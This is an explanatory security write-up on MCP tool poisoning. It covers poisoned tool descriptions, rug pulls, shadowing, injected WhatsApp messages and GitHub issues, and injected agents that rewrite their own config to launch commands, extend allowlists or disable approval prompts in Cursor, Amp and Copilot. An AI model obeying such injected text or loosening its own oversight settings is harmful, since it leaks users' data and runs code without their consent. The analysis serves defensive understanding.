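# Tool poisoning in the Model Context Protocol: how content an agent reads can change its tools

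## How MCP gives an agent its tools, and where trust is decided

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI agents to outside software such as Slack, code repositories and issue trackers. An agent here is a language model that a program runs in a loop so that the model can call tools and act on what they return. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released MCP in late 2024. By July 2026, the project reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main developer kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

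Tool poisoning is the manipulation of an agent through the definitions or settings of its tools. It first drew wide attention in April 2025, when researchers hid instructions to the model in a tool's description. Within a few months, they had found a less direct form, in which someone posts a message or files an issue that an agent reads while doing a routine job for its user. The text leads the agent to rewrite the file that lists its own tools. That file often also holds the command that starts each tool, so a chat message can cause a program to run on the user's computer. All of this can happen while MCP is working normally.

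### One request, from start-up to answer

Suppose a developer types "summarise this Slack channel" into a coding assistant such as Cursor, Kiro or Claude Code. The assistant is the host, the application that runs the agent and connects it to its tools. The tools for reading Slack come from an MCP server, a program that offers tools to agents. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the host connects to the server through a client, a component inside the host that handles the connection to exactly one server.

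When the host starts up, before the developer types anything, it reads a configuration file that lists the MCP servers to load, and starts or contacts each one. It then sends each server a `tools/list` request. The server replies with a list of its tools. Each tool has a name, a schema of the arguments it accepts, and a tool description, which is text written for the model about what the tool does and how to call it. The Slack server might offer `read_channel`, with the description "Returns recent messages from a channel" and one argument, the channel's name. The host puts these descriptions into the model's context, which is all the text the model reads before it produces its next output.

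The host adds the developer's request to that text, and the model outputs a request to call `read_channel` with the channel's name. The model can't connect to Slack itself, so the host handles the tool request. The host may first prompt the user to approve the call. The client then sends the server a `tools/call` message, and the server fetches the posts from Slack and returns them as a tool result. The host adds the result to the context and runs the model again. The model then either calls another tool or writes the summary.

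The *Tools* chapter of the Model Context Protocol specification (2026) lets a server change its tools over time and notify the client, which then fetches the list again. The model may therefore read a different description from the one a careful user checked earlier.

One of MCP's stated design principles is that a server should not see the whole conversation or the other servers, and that the full history stays with the host. This stops the Slack server from reading what the issue tracker returned, but it doesn't separate what the servers send to the model. All of that ends up in one context, where the model reads the server author's descriptions, the user's request and the posts of anyone who can write in the channel.

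### What a server entry contains

The configuration file is usually a short piece of JSON, a plain-text format for structured data. The example below has one local server, which runs on the user's machine, and one remote server.

```json
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "slack": {
      "command": "node",
      "args": ["slack-server.js"],
      "env": { "SLACK_TOKEN": "placeholder" }
    },
    "issue-tracker": {
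      "type": "http",
      "url": "address-of-the-remote-server"
    }
  }
}
```

The local entry has a name ("slack"), a command, the command's arguments, and environment variables, which are values the new process receives when it starts, typically an access key. To load this server, the host runs `node slack-server.js`, as if the developer had typed it into a terminal. *MCP Configuration Poisoning*, by the software security company Checkmarx, singles out the command and its arguments as the fields that control what runs on the machine.

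The configuration format allows any command, not just one that starts an MCP server. If somebody replaces `node` with `echo` and the argument with `hello`, the host will run `echo hello`. The host will report an error when it finds no server, but by then the command has run with whatever rights the host has. Permission to write one line in this file can therefore amount to permission to run a program. Software other than the host can also trigger the command by loading the file. Checkmarx's researchers found that Snyk's Agent Scan, a tool that checks MCP set-ups for security problems, ran the commands in a project's configuration file while scanning it. Snyk has since fixed this.

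The location of the configuration file also matters, because a coding agent needs to write to the project folder to be useful. Cursor reads one configuration file in that folder, for tools specific to the project, and another in the user's home folder, for tools available everywhere. Cursor also lets an entry refer to the project folder by a variable, so the command can start a script stored there. An attacker might then change the script and leave the entry alone, and a user who checks only the configuration file would see no difference.

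A remote entry has an address instead of a command, and sometimes headers that carry credentials. The server runs on somebody else's machine, so adding the entry doesn't start a program on the user's. But it lets whoever runs the server put text in the agent's context through the server's descriptions and results, and the agent may send the server data as arguments. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025), a survey of MCP security, repeats a warning that people confuse local executables with remote servers and so misjudge what each can reach. The two are easy to confuse because their entries sit in the same file and differ by only a field or two. Claude Code treats an entry with no stated type as a local server, and rejects one that has an address but no type.

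Hosts also keep different settings in their configuration files. Kiro's *Configuration* page, for the command-line version of Amazon's coding tool, lists fields that switch off a whole server or particular tools, so a change to the file could switch them back on. In VS Code's *MCP configuration reference*, Microsoft notes that the property tables describe its own editor's format, not a schema that all MCP clients share. Any defence that inspects these files therefore has to handle each host's format.

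### Why a message can act as an instruction

In indirect prompt injection, someone other than the user hides instructions in content that an agent reads. In the Slack example, one post in the channel would address the assistant instead of colleagues. The developer, who asked for a summary, never sees the post or sees it too late.

Conventional software can reliably prevent this kind of problem. For example, a database can receive a query and the user's values through separate channels, and it will then never execute a value as a command, whatever the value contains. Language models have no equivalent safeguard. The host can mark which text came from the user and which from a tool, and developers train models to weigh the two differently. But those markers are part of the same sequence of text as everything else, and the model's preference for one source over another is a learned tendency.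 No component inside the model checks where a sentence came from before the model acts on it. Training can lower the attack success rate, the share of test runs in which the attacker's goal is reached, but it does not turn the tendency into a rule.

The Model Context Protocol maintainers (2026) wrote in March that models follow instructions in content and cannot reliably tell the user's instructions from those an attacker has embedded in a web page, an email or a calendar event. They recount a demonstration that combined a malicious calendar entry, an MCP server for reading the calendar, and a tool for running code on the user's machine, each of which worked as its maker intended.

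Security engineers call a program in the agent's position a confused deputy, meaning that someone can trick it into misusing its own authority. The standard example is a compiler with permission to write to a billing file that its users may not touch. A user asks the compiler to save its output under the billing file's name, and the compiler overwrites the accounts. An agent is in the same position whenever it reads text from people who have fewer rights than its own user. The operating system offers little protection, because a write by the agent looks like a write by the developer who started it. *ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems from the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, makes the same point without using the term, stating that whoever takes control of a local agent's behaviour effectively gains the agent's level of access.

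To assess the risk of data theft, the maintainers use the programmer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta" test: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. An agent with all three is vulnerable to theft by anyone who controls part of what it reads. Configuration rewriting, in which an injected agent changes its own or another agent's tool or permission settings, requires only untrusted content and the ability to edit the file that stores those settings. An agent that can edit files freely may therefore be able to gain terminal access even if the user has denied it.

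### Four places where someone should decide

An attack has to cross four boundaries to get from the Slack post to a running program. At each one, MCP's designers or the host's makers intend for someone to decide whether to let it through.

| Boundary | What crosses it | Who is meant to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Outside author to model context | A post, issue or web page by someone other than the user | The host, which controls what the model reads |
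| Context to tool call | The model's request to use a tool with particular arguments | The user, at the approval step |
| Tool call to configuration file | A change to the servers or permissions the host will load | The user, provided the host recognises the file as special |
| Configuration file to running process | The command in a local server's entry | The user, by trusting the server or the project folder |

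Hardly anyone decides whether to trust text from outside authors before it enters the model's context. The specification requires servers to sanitise tool results and recommends that clients validate them before passing them to the model. But a Slack server is working correctly when it returns a post exactly as written. A client can check the result against a schema, but that only confirms that a field contains text and doesn't show what the text is for. The Model Context Protocol documentation leaves context management to each application. According to the maintainers, most clients treat installing a server as the sign of trust and make no further distinctions. Installing a Slack server therefore, in effect, extends that trust to everyone who can post in Slack. The influence of a post can also last beyond a single request. MITRE gives the example of an agent in a shared Slack channel, where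 one person's malicious message affects how the agent later deals with the others.

Responsibility is clearer at the boundary between context and tool call. MCP's tools are "model-controlled", meaning that the model may choose and call them by itself, but the specification says a human should always be able to deny a call. In technical standards, "should" marks a recommendation, whereas a requirement would use "must". Gaire and colleagues describe this human approval as the primary and often the only line of defence, but it is a weak one. MCP's maintainers observe that developers of autonomous agents regard confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxing, which confines a program to a limited set of files and connections. Servers can label their tools as read-only or destructive to help the host decide when to ask for approval, but a dishonest server can lie, and the maintainers advise against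 treating these labels as enforcement. Some hosts block certain tools while the current turn contains untrusted text. MITRE notes that an attacker can get around this by writing an instruction that takes effect only at a later turn or keyword.

A write to the configuration file deserves a stricter decision than other tool calls, but nothing in MCP's messages distinguishes it from any other edit. Often the write does not pass through MCP at all, since many hosts have a built-in file editor. The host therefore has to know which files hold its own settings and treat them as protected paths, meaning files or folders that the agent may not write to without the user's explicit approval. This duty belongs with the host because the specification makes it responsible for consent and for controlling which connections exist, and the configuration file stores the user's choice of connections. If an agent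 can edit that file by following instructions in a Slack post, the post's author can choose the connections instead of the user, as happened in Cursor in the summer of 2025.

In the last step, the host starts the server listed in the file. Microsoft warns in its VS Code documentation that MCP servers can run arbitrary code on the user's machine, and the editor asks the user to confirm trust the first time a server starts. Other hosts rely on workspace trust, a one-time decision to trust a project folder and the settings in it. Both methods depend on the server's entry in the file staying the same after the user agrees to it, or on the host detecting the change. Checkmarx's researchers report that many tools that work with code projects start whatever the file lists without asking, and that when a tool does ask, an attacker can sometimes forge the content of the prompt. Once the server is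 running, it is an ordinary program whose actions are not covered by the approval step, which applies to the agent's actions. The program starts again whenever the host loads the file.

### Two senses of tool poisoning, and MITRE's entry

Many papers use "tool poisoning" only for description poisoning, the April 2025 case, in which a server's author hides instructions to the model in a tool description. In its wider sense, the term covers any manipulation of an agent through its tools' definitions or settings, including configuration rewriting. In description poisoning, the server is malicious and its text reaches the model at start-up, so the tool can do harm even if nobody calls it. In configuration rewriting, every server may be benign at first. The attacker is a third party whose text arrives through a tool result, and the attack produces the poisoned settings. A scanner that reads tool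 descriptions could therefore catch description poisoning, but it would find no sign of configuration rewriting until the damage was done.

MITRE classifies these attacks somewhat differently. Its entry for AI Agent Tool Poisoning, revised in July 2026, covers a tool's definition, its executable code, and responses that a malicious tool deliberately falsifies. A separate entry, AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning, covers malicious data that a benign tool retrieves faithfully. Under this scheme, a malicious Slack post passed along by a benign server is data poisoning that leads to indirect prompt injection, and the resulting change to the agent's settings is a third technique.

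MITRE added that technique, *Modify AI Agent Configuration* (AML.T0081), to ATLAS on 30 September 2025. MITRE defines it as altering the configuration files of AI agents on a system so that the changes "persist beyond the life of a single agent" and affect every agent that shares the configuration. An attacker may change the system prompt (the host's standing instructions to the model), the agent's knowledge sources, or the settings of connected tools. These changes could redirect tools to malicious services, plant covert instructions that leak data, or switch off the controls that require human oversight. MITRE rates the technique "Demonstrated", a grade below "Realized", which it reserves for techniques that attackers have used in real incidents.

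ATLAS lists this technique under two of the attacker's aims, Persistence (keeping a foothold across restarts) and Defense Evasion (avoiding detection), but not under Execution (getting malicious code to run). That seems right for a changed system prompt, but it is incomplete for a local server's configuration entry, because the altered setting there is itself a command. The definition also doesn't specify who edits the file. An intruder who already has access to the machine could do it by hand, whereas in configuration rewriting the agent makes the edit, using the access its user gave it.

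## April to June 2025: poisoned tool descriptions and poisoned issues

Researchers began this line of work with attacks that put instructions into text the host was already passing to the model and left the user's settings unchanged. They used tool descriptions first and, within days, the messages that tools return.

### The calculator tool

On 1 April 2025, Invariant Labs, which develops security software for agents, published *MCP Security Notification*. The notification describes a test of Cursor with a tool for adding two numbers. Invariant coined the name "Tool Poisoning Attack" for what its researchers found, by which it meant only description poisoning.

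The tool, `add`, took two numbers and a text argument called `sidenote`, which addition doesn't need. Its description began with an ordinary line about adding numbers, followed by a claim, addressed to the model, that the tool would fail unless the model first read two files and passed their contents as `sidenote`. One was Cursor's configuration file in the user's home folder, where people often keep the access keys for their other MCP servers. The other was the user's private SSH key, which is used instead of a password to log in to other computers. The description also included instructions not to mention the files and to talk about the mathematics of addition instead.

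The model complied, and the user approved the call without being able to see that its argument contained an SSH key. Cursor did not display tool descriptions, and its approval dialog showed only a simplified summary of the call. Even the expanded dialog did not show the key. The Model Context Protocol specification now recommends that clients show users a tool's inputs before sending them, to prevent such leaks.

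Whether the files left the machine depends on where the server runs. Luca Beurer-Kellner, one of the two researchers, wrote in a personal account that the test server was a small local one, and the published code only receives the side note. The files had reached a program that an attacker would control, but that program would still have had to send them on. In *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems*, Willison (2025) added a web request to a simplified version of the tool that posts the side note to an outside address. A remote server would not need the added request, because the tool call itself would send the files off the machine.

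Invariant Labs blamed MCP's security model for assuming that tool descriptions are trustworthy. But the version of the specification then in force (copy hosted by Glama, 2025) advised implementers to treat descriptions of tool behaviour as untrusted unless they came from a trusted server. Even a host that follows this advice has to give the model the description, because the model needs it to use the tool. Invariant Labs wanted hosts to show users the full description and mark the parts that only the model would otherwise see.

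Showing the text helps only if all of it is visible. *MCP*, a 2025 post on the security blog Embrace The Red, demonstrated a tool description containing invisible Unicode characters. Claude Desktop's interface displayed nothing unusual, but the model read the hidden characters and called a different tool before the one the user had asked for. The post also reported that tool descriptions supplied through an older way of connecting tools could steer ChatGPT, so the weakness was not limited to MCP.

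All of these demonstrations used prepared tools. They showed that the attack was possible but did not measure its success rate. MCPTox and other tests measured that later.

### A description that changes after approval

Many readers replied that they would never install a calculator with such a description. Beurer-Kellner answered that someone could publish a useful tool, wait for people to adopt it, and add the instructions to its description weeks later. The researchers called this a rug pull, a term from cryptocurrency fraud.

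The attack works because MCP lets a server change its tools after installation. The server first returns a harmless description, and the user approves the tool. When the host next fetches the tool list, the server returns the same tool name with a different description. If the host has recorded only that the user approved this server or this tool, the change does not trigger a new approval request.

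Servers have legitimate reasons to change their tools, so the design error is in the hosts, which apply a user's approval of one description to a later one the user has never seen. In a Hacker News discussion of the article *The "S" in MCP Stands for Security*, Beurer-Kellner wrote that neither Claude nor Cursor notified users of such changes at the time. Willison thought hosts could prevent at least this variant by showing users the initial descriptions and alerting them to any change. Invariant also proposed pinning, in which the host stores a fingerprint of the approved description and compares it with later versions.

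Beurer-Kellner had warned that a server could change its tools for one chosen user. The July 2026 text of the Model Context Protocol specification now forbids servers from varying their set of tools between connections, although the set may still depend on the caller's permissions. This makes honest servers more predictable, but a malicious server can ignore the rule. The specification also recommends that servers announce changes to their tool list, but it does not require clients to ask the user for approval again.

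The problem persisted into 2026. In June, Microsoft (2026) described a company's finance agent connected to an outside service for checking invoices. The service's developer changes only the tool description, and the agent begins attaching a summary of thirty unpaid invoices to its requests. The change takes effect without review unless it triggers a new approval. Microsoft writes that the example reflects techniques observed in 2026 against a growing range of enterprise agents, but does not name an affected organisation or say who observed the techniques.

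### One server's text, another server's tools

The calculator attack required the agent to call the malicious tool. In a second experiment, Invariant Labs removed that requirement. The researchers connected Cursor to a trusted server with a tool for sending email and to a malicious server with another bogus calculator. The calculator's description contained a false technical rule that the email tool had to send all messages to one particular address, from which a proxy would forward them to the real recipient.

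The user then asked the agent to email someone. The agent called the trusted tool but entered the attacker's address instead of the recipient the user had named. The email server received a valid request from an authorised client. The agent never called the calculator, and the change was visible in the conversation log only in the arguments of the email call. The researchers named the technique shadowing.

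Although MCP keeps the servers separate, the model reads all their tool descriptions together and can carry out one server's instructions with another's tools. Sandboxing the malicious server would not prevent this, because that server only has to supply text.

Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025), published on 7 April, described an attack that combined shadowing with a changed description. The user had connected an agent to their WhatsApp account through a trusted server and also installed a server offering a fact of the day. On its first launch, the fact-of-the-day server gave its tool a harmless description. From the second launch onwards, it returned a description containing false rules about sending WhatsApp messages. The rules required the agent to replace the recipient's number with the attacker's and append the results of any earlier request to list the user's chats.

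The next time the user asked the agent to send a message, the agent included the chat history if it was already in the agent's context. The message went through WhatsApp from the user's own account. Encryption did not prevent the leak, because the agent had legitimate access to the readable text.

Cursor asked the user to approve the message, but the dialog showed a phone number instead of a contact's name, and few people would recognize the number from memory. The message looked like a short greeting because a long run of spaces pushed the stolen text past the right edge of the box, and Cursor hid the scrollbar that might have revealed it. This failure is more awkward than the one in the calculator test because the dialog contained the complete argument, but users could find it only by scrolling sideways.

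### Effects before the first call

Later in April, the security company Trail of Bits gave the underlying problem another name, line jumping, because a tool description starts to influence the model before the user is asked to consent to a tool call. The company's *Jumping the line* points out that this influence begins once the host has fetched the list of tools and added it to the context. MCP requires the user's consent before a host invokes a tool, which is too late to prevent this.

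Its researchers wrote a tool description in which they claimed that the user's computer ran an unusual variant of Linux, on which every command needed a certain prefix. The prefix was actually a command that made the user's home folder readable and writable by every account on the machine. In their tests, Claude Desktop and other applications followed the instruction when working with other tools, even though the agent had never called the tool whose description contained it.

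A malicious description can influence the model before any tool is called, but loading it does not by itself change the permissions on a folder. Another tool, or a user who copies the altered command from the chat, still has to run it, and the host may ask for approval at that point. The attacker avoids only the approval step for the malicious tool. Trail of Bits argued that the remaining check is weak because users can set Cursor and similar editors to run commands automatically. People also tend to ask an assistant about matters they don't know well, so they may not notice a wrong prefix on a command. The company also suggested, but did not test, that a description could make the model write insecure code or play down security warnings, neither of which would require a tool call.

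Trail of Bits' follow-up of 23 April, *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025), describes a supposed spelling checker whose description contained an instruction for the model to send it the whole conversation once the user had typed a common phrase such as "thank you". This attack did require the agent to call the malicious tool. The server behaved normally until the phrase came up, by which time the conversation might contain passwords or business plans. An attacker could also use text in the format of an account number as the trigger, so that the tool would collect only conversations worth stealing.

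### An honest server and a malicious issue

On 9 April, Invariant Labs added to its WhatsApp page an experiment that needed no malicious server. The attacker sent the user a WhatsApp message containing instructions for the agent. When the agent listed the user's chats, the trusted server returned the message, and the agent followed the instructions and leaked the user's contacts.

Poisoning a tool's result was harder than poisoning its description. The text from the first experiment didn't work unchanged, but the attack succeeded once the researchers made their message imitate the end of a record in the server's output, so that what followed appeared to be outside the record. They suspected that results were harder to poison because developers train models to give them less authority than tool descriptions, and because results are less prominent in the context.

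Seven weeks later, in *GitHub MCP Exploited* (26 May 2025), Invariant Labs applied the same method to GitHub's official MCP server, which is much more widely used and lets an agent read and change a user's code repositories. The researchers set up a demonstration account with several private repositories and a public one containing a small Pacman game. Anyone with a GitHub account can file an issue (a bug report or suggestion) on a public repository.

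The attack began with such an issue, written to look like a complaint that the game's author deserved more recognition. According to Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited*, it contained a request to add a section about the author to the project's introductory file, using information from all of the author's repositories and listing the others they were working on. It also included an assurance that the author didn't care about privacy.

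The owner then asked Claude 4 Opus, running in Claude Desktop, to look at the open issues. The agent fetched them from the public repository and found the request. It used the owner's access to read the private repositories, wrote the new section, and submitted it to the public repository as a pull request, a proposed change that anyone can read. The pull request included the names of private projects, the owner's plan to move to South America, and the owner's salary.

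By default, Claude Desktop asked the owner to approve each tool call. Invariant Labs pointed out that many users select "Always Allow" and stop watching. DevClass added in *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* that approving every call protects users only if they check the details, which becomes a burden when an agent makes many calls. Reading issues, reading a file and opening a pull request are normal steps in maintaining software. The harm came from their order, because the agent read the malicious text, then read private data and published it.

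GitHub's server alone supplied the private data, untrusted text and way to publish that make up Willison's lethal trifecta. He had earlier worried that users would assemble these from several servers. A commenter in the Hacker News thread *GitHub MCP exploited* replied that GitHub already offers access tokens restricted to one repository. Such a token would have protected the private data in this case, though the agent might still have followed the issue's instructions within the public repository. Invariant proposed a similar restriction in the host, limiting an agent to one repository per session.

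The company also argued, too strongly, that GitHub could not solve the problem by changing its server, because the server had no bug. Although GitHub could not make the agent distinguish requests from reports, it could control which reports the agent received. In December 2025, GitHub introduced an optional lockdown mode for public repositories, which hides issues and comments from the agent if their authors lack permission to change the code. DevClass had called an early proposal of this kind crude, because it would also remove many useful contributions from outsiders.

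GitHub's other changes do less to prevent this attack. In August 2025, GitHub started blocking tool calls that would place exposed credentials in public repositories, which does not cover a salary or a project's name. Since December, its server has also removed invisible text from issues by default, but the request in the Pacman issue was in plain English and needed no hidden characters.

### What "install only trusted servers" would have prevented

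The usual advice in these months was to connect only to servers from trusted sources. The blog den.dev likened local MCP servers to any other software and recommended sticking to established publishers. Embrace The Red suggested using GitHub's own server instead of an unknown developer's version.

A commenter in the April Hacker News discussion went further, arguing that a local MCP server runs with the user's rights, so it can read the SSH key directly without tricking a model into fetching it. This is correct for a local server without a sandbox, and in that case the calculator demonstration adds little to what malicious software could already do. But a remote server has no access to the user's files until the agent sends them. Another commenter gave the example of a user who lets an agent read a key and also connects the agent to a weather service. The user may not realise that the weather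 company can now obtain the key.

Trust in the server's author settles some of the attacks and has no bearing on others, as the table shows.

| Attack | Who must be malicious | Boundary that fails | Would trusted servers prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator tool | The server's author | The description enters the context unseen, and the approval step hides the arguments | Yes |
| Description changed after approval | The server's author, or someone who later takes control of the server | The host applies an old approval to new text | Only while the server remains trustworthy |
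| Shadowing | The author of any connected server | Text from one server governs the use of another server's tools | Yes, if every connected server is trustworthy |
| WhatsApp message | Anyone with the user's number | An outsider's text enters the context through a tool result | No |
| GitHub issue | Anyone with a GitHub account | An outsider's text enters the context, and the agent then publishes private data | No |

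The advice is therefore sound against malicious publishers, if a user applies it to every server and keeps checking after installation. It fails in the last two cases because the servers were trustworthy. A developer who followed Embrace The Red's suggestion and chose GitHub's official server would have been using the same software as the owner of the Pacman game. In March 2026, the Model Context Protocol maintainers wrote that the level of risk is a property of the whole session, since users routinely combine tools from several servers. Vetting one publisher does not cover the other servers' tools in the session, or the people who can write in the places that the publisher's tools read.

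None of the five attacks changed a setting on the user's machine. In the calculator test, the agent opened Cursor's configuration file, but only to copy the keys inside. Once the user removed the malicious server, or the injected text left the context, the agent had the same tools and permissions as before.

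## July to December 2025: agents rewrite their own settings

In mid-2025, several researchers independently used prompt injection to make agents edit the files that control which tools an agent has and which actions need the user's approval. In each product, the agent could write files without waiting for the user's approval, and the host kept its own settings in files the agent could edit.

### From a Slack channel to a running program

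Ofir Abu, a researcher at the security company Aim Security, called an attack on Cursor "CurXecute". In June, the company's research group, Aim Labs, had published EchoLeak, an attack in which a single incoming email made the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data it could read. The group turned to Cursor next because Cursor's agent runs on the developer's machine with the developer's permissions.

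*When Public Prompts Turn Into Local Shells* (Abu, 2025) describes an attack that starts from an ordinary set-up. The user adds a Slack MCP server through Cursor's own interface, and an attacker posts a message in a public Slack channel. The user then opens a new chat and asks the agent to summarise their Slack messages. With no further action from the user, the attack crosses all four boundaries between outside text and a running program.

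An outside author's text enters the model's context when the Slack server returns the post and Cursor passes it to the model with the user's other messages. As in the GitHub attack in May, the server is not malicious, and nobody makes a decision at this point.

Next, the post prompts the model to "improve" `mcp.json`, the file in which Cursor lists its MCP servers, and the model calls Cursor's file editor to add an entry. Cursor showed the user each such edit as a suggestion to accept or reject, but it saved the edit to disk before the user answered, so the approval step came too late to stop the attack.

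The tool call was able to change the configuration file because Cursor let the edit through. A host should hold back edits to protected paths.

Finally, Cursor ran the command in the new entry. It did this for any new entry as soon as the entry appeared in the file, without asking the user to trust the server. Abu's command created an empty file in the user's home folder instead of starting a server, and the empty file appeared before the user could respond to the suggestion.

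Aim's researchers considered the automatic start the core cause. "Even if the edit is rejected, the code execution had already happened", they told the security news site The Hacker News (2025). Holding the edit back until the user accepted it would also have stopped the attack, as long as the user read the suggestion carefully. But a hurried user could easily have mistaken Abu's entry for part of the job, because it was named `slack_summary` and would have appeared moments after the user asked for a summary of Slack.

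The same attack could arrive through any server that returns text from outsiders, such as the issue trackers, customer support inboxes and search engines Abu mentions. Abu reports a single demonstration, without giving an attack success rate or naming the model Cursor was running. The post, which advertises Aim's protection software, calls the pattern "intrinsic" to AI agents. This fairly describes how models treat injected text, but Cursor's developers had chosen to save edits before approval and to start new servers without asking. They could reverse those choices, and they merged a patch the day after Abu's report.

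### Cursor's version of the flaw

Aim reported the problem privately on 7 July 2025, and Cursor merged a patch on 8 July. The patch reached users three weeks later in version 1.3, which The Hacker News dates to 29 July. Abu published the post on 1 August. The copy on the Cato Networks website is dated 8 January 2025, which can't be right because the text describes events of June and July. Someone evidently swapped the day and month.

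On 5 August, the flaw appeared in the CVE catalogue, the public list of known software vulnerabilities, as CVE-2025-54135. The official entry, MITRE's *Cursor Agent is vulnerable to prompt injection via MCP Special Files* (2025), describes a different weakness from the one in Abu's post. Cursor let its agent write files in the project folder without approval. It asked before the agent edited an existing dotfile (a file or folder whose name begins with a dot, often used for settings), but not before the agent created a new one. If a project had no `mcp.json`, the file that lists its MCP servers, an injected agent could create one and Cursor would run the command inside. Projects that already had the file were therefore safer.

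| | Aim Labs | CVE record |
|---|---|---|
| File | `~/.cursor/mcp.json` in the user's home folder, which applies to every project | `.cursor/mcp.json` in the project folder |
| Flaw | Cursor saves an edit before the user decides, and starts new entries at once | Cursor asks before an edit to a dotfile, but not before the creation of one |
| Condition | The agent reads outsiders' text through an MCP server | The agent reads injected text, and the project has no `mcp.json` yet |
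| Fixed version | 1.3 | 1.3.9 |
| Severity | 8.6 | 8.6 (other databases list 8.5 and 9.8) |

The record does not fit Abu's demonstration well. A gap in the rule for new project files would not explain how the agent changed the global file, which lies outside the project folder. That file probably existed already, because the user had just added a Slack server through Cursor's interface. Cursor's own advisory is worded broadly enough to cover both accounts. SecurityWeek's *Several Vulnerabilities Patched in AI Code Editor Cursor* quotes it as describing an agent that writes "sensitive MCP files on the host" and then runs code by adding a new server.

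Neither Aim nor Cursor has explained the difference. The one CVE number probably covers two ways to reach the same result. A tester checking another host for "the CurXecute flaw" would therefore have to find out whether the host prompts the user both before creating a settings file and before changing one, whether it waits for the answer before saving, and whether it starts new entries automatically.

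The advisory also describes the injection as "a separate prompt injection vulnerability" that an attacker has to chain with Cursor's flaw. That wording suggests a second bug that somebody else might fix, but an agent that reads Slack receives text from outsiders as part of its normal input.

The disagreement about which version contained the fix affected anyone who updated in the last days of July and then stopped updating. Versions 1.3 and 1.3.9 were different builds. In *Cursor v1.3*, a thread on Cursor's forum, one user lists build 1.3.6, dated 30 July. AhnLab's *Cursor Security Update Advisory (CVE-2025-54135)* gives 1.2.1 as the last affected version and 1.3.9 as the patched one, but doesn't cover the builds in between. Tenable's *CVE-2025-54135, CVE-2025-54136* has the same numbers, apart from what looks like a misprint. Perhaps version 1.3 fixed what Abu had reported and 1.3.9 closed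 the gap for new dotfiles, but neither company has confirmed this. Version 1.3.9 is the safer one to treat as the fix. Tenable gives 1.3 as the fix for MCPoison, a separate flaw in how Cursor remembered which servers a user had approved.

Severity scores run from 0 to 10 and are calculated from the scorer's ratings of how hard the attack is and how much harm it does. The record's 8.6 appears to be a mistake, because the formula gives 8.5 for the ratings listed beside it. GCVE's entry of the same title (2025) lists the corrected 8.5 next to a score of 9.8 from analysts at NIST, the US standards agency. In the ratings submitted with the record, the attack is complex and requires some basic access, while NIST's analysts rated it as simple and open to anyone. Both descriptions can be right, depending on where the agent reads. A public Slack channel is normally open only to members of that workspace,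 whereas anyone with an account can file an issue on a public repository.

Brett Gustafson of the AI security company Lakera later found and reported a gap in Cursor's protection of `mcp.json`. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-59944 Detail*, Cursor up to version 1.6.23 used a case-sensitive check to identify sensitive files, but the standard file systems on Windows and macOS ignore case. An injected agent could ask for the file with one letter of its name capitalised. Cursor's check would not recognise the name, and the operating system would open the real file.

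### Amp: a new server or a longer list of allowed commands

In August 2025, Johann Rehberger, the security researcher behind the blog Embrace The Red, published about one report a day on flaws in AI products. Willison's *The Summer of Johann* (2025) lists ten products and tools the series had covered by mid-August. *Agentic ProbLLMs* (2026), a later conference paper on the series, reports a total of more than two dozen previously unknown vulnerabilities.

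One of the products was Amp, a coding agent from Sourcegraph. Amp stored its settings in the user's personal VS Code settings file, outside any project. Rehberger considers this a generally good location, because most agents can write only inside the project folder. But Amp could write files elsewhere on the machine without the developer's approval, so the location offered no protection.

Embrace The Red's *Amp Code* describes two ways to use that write access to run commands. In the demonstration, Rehberger hid instructions in a comment at the top of a small program and asked the agent about the file. The agent added a new MCP server to the settings, and Amp launched it immediately. The server was a short script that opened the calculator, a common way to show that an attacker could have run anything.

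The other route is to loosen the approval rules. Amp kept an allowlist of terminal commands that the agent could run without asking. An agent under prompt injection could add commands to that list and then run them through its normal terminal tool. Rehberger's example added a common download program and a command shell, and he notes that a single wildcard would permit every command.

Registering a server takes only one action by the agent, because the host then runs the server's program even if the model refuses every later request. Extending the allowlist runs nothing by itself, so the agent has to make another tool call, in the same session or a later one. But the change is harder to notice. A developer reviewing the settings might wonder about an unfamiliar server, but could easily believe they had allowed a common command themselves. The looser rule also stays in place, so the next attacker's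 injected text would not need to change the settings.

The two changes affect different boundaries. A new server entry exploits the step where the host starts a process from its configuration file, at which point it should check that the user trusts the server. An extended allowlist removes the approval step between context and tool call for the listed commands. A host that checks for trust before starting servers is therefore still open to the second attack if its agent can edit the allowlist.

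Version 1.3 of Cursor also dropped its denylist, a list of commands that the agent could not run automatically, after researchers at the security company Backslash found at least four ways around it. The Hacker News reported that Cursor replaced it with an allowlist, which lists the commands that the agent can run automatically. An allowlist is safer because nobody has to anticipate every way to disguise a forbidden command, but it only works if the agent can't edit it.

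Rehberger found the Amp flaw in early July 2025, and Sourcegraph fixed it within a few days of the report. Rehberger also noted that an agent that can extend its own permissions could do so without an attacker while trying to finish a task, although the demonstration did not test this.

### GitHub Copilot: switching off every question

GitHub Copilot is a coding assistant that runs inside VS Code, Microsoft's code editor. In agent mode, Copilot could create and change files in the project folder without approval, and VS Code saved the changes immediately. VS Code also reads some of its settings from a file in that folder. Rehberger found that one of those settings turned off all confirmations for tool calls. The setting was experimental, but it was available in every standard installation.

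In Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot*, the attack begins with injected text in a source file, a web page, an issue or a tool result. The agent adds the setting to the project's settings file, creating the file if necessary. Copilot immediately stops asking for approval, without a restart. The agent then calls its terminal tool, and VS Code runs the command. The attack relaxes approval as in Amp, but one line covers all the agent's tools instead of a few terminal commands.

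The attack worked on Windows, macOS and Linux, and the injected text could include a different command for each. Rehberger used it to make Copilot download malware and connect the machine to a remote control server. The post also describes how a program running on a developer's computer could spread the attack by adding the injected text to the developer's other projects. Colleagues who downloaded those projects would pass it on. A version with invisible characters worked several times, but models often refused it, and VS Code usually warns about such characters.

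Rehberger reported the flaw to Microsoft on 29 June 2025. Microsoft reproduced it and replied some weeks later that it was already tracking the problem. Microsoft fixed it in its monthly security updates on 12 August. Markus Vervier of Persistent Security had also reported the flaw, and the researcher Ari Marzouk seems to have found it in parallel.

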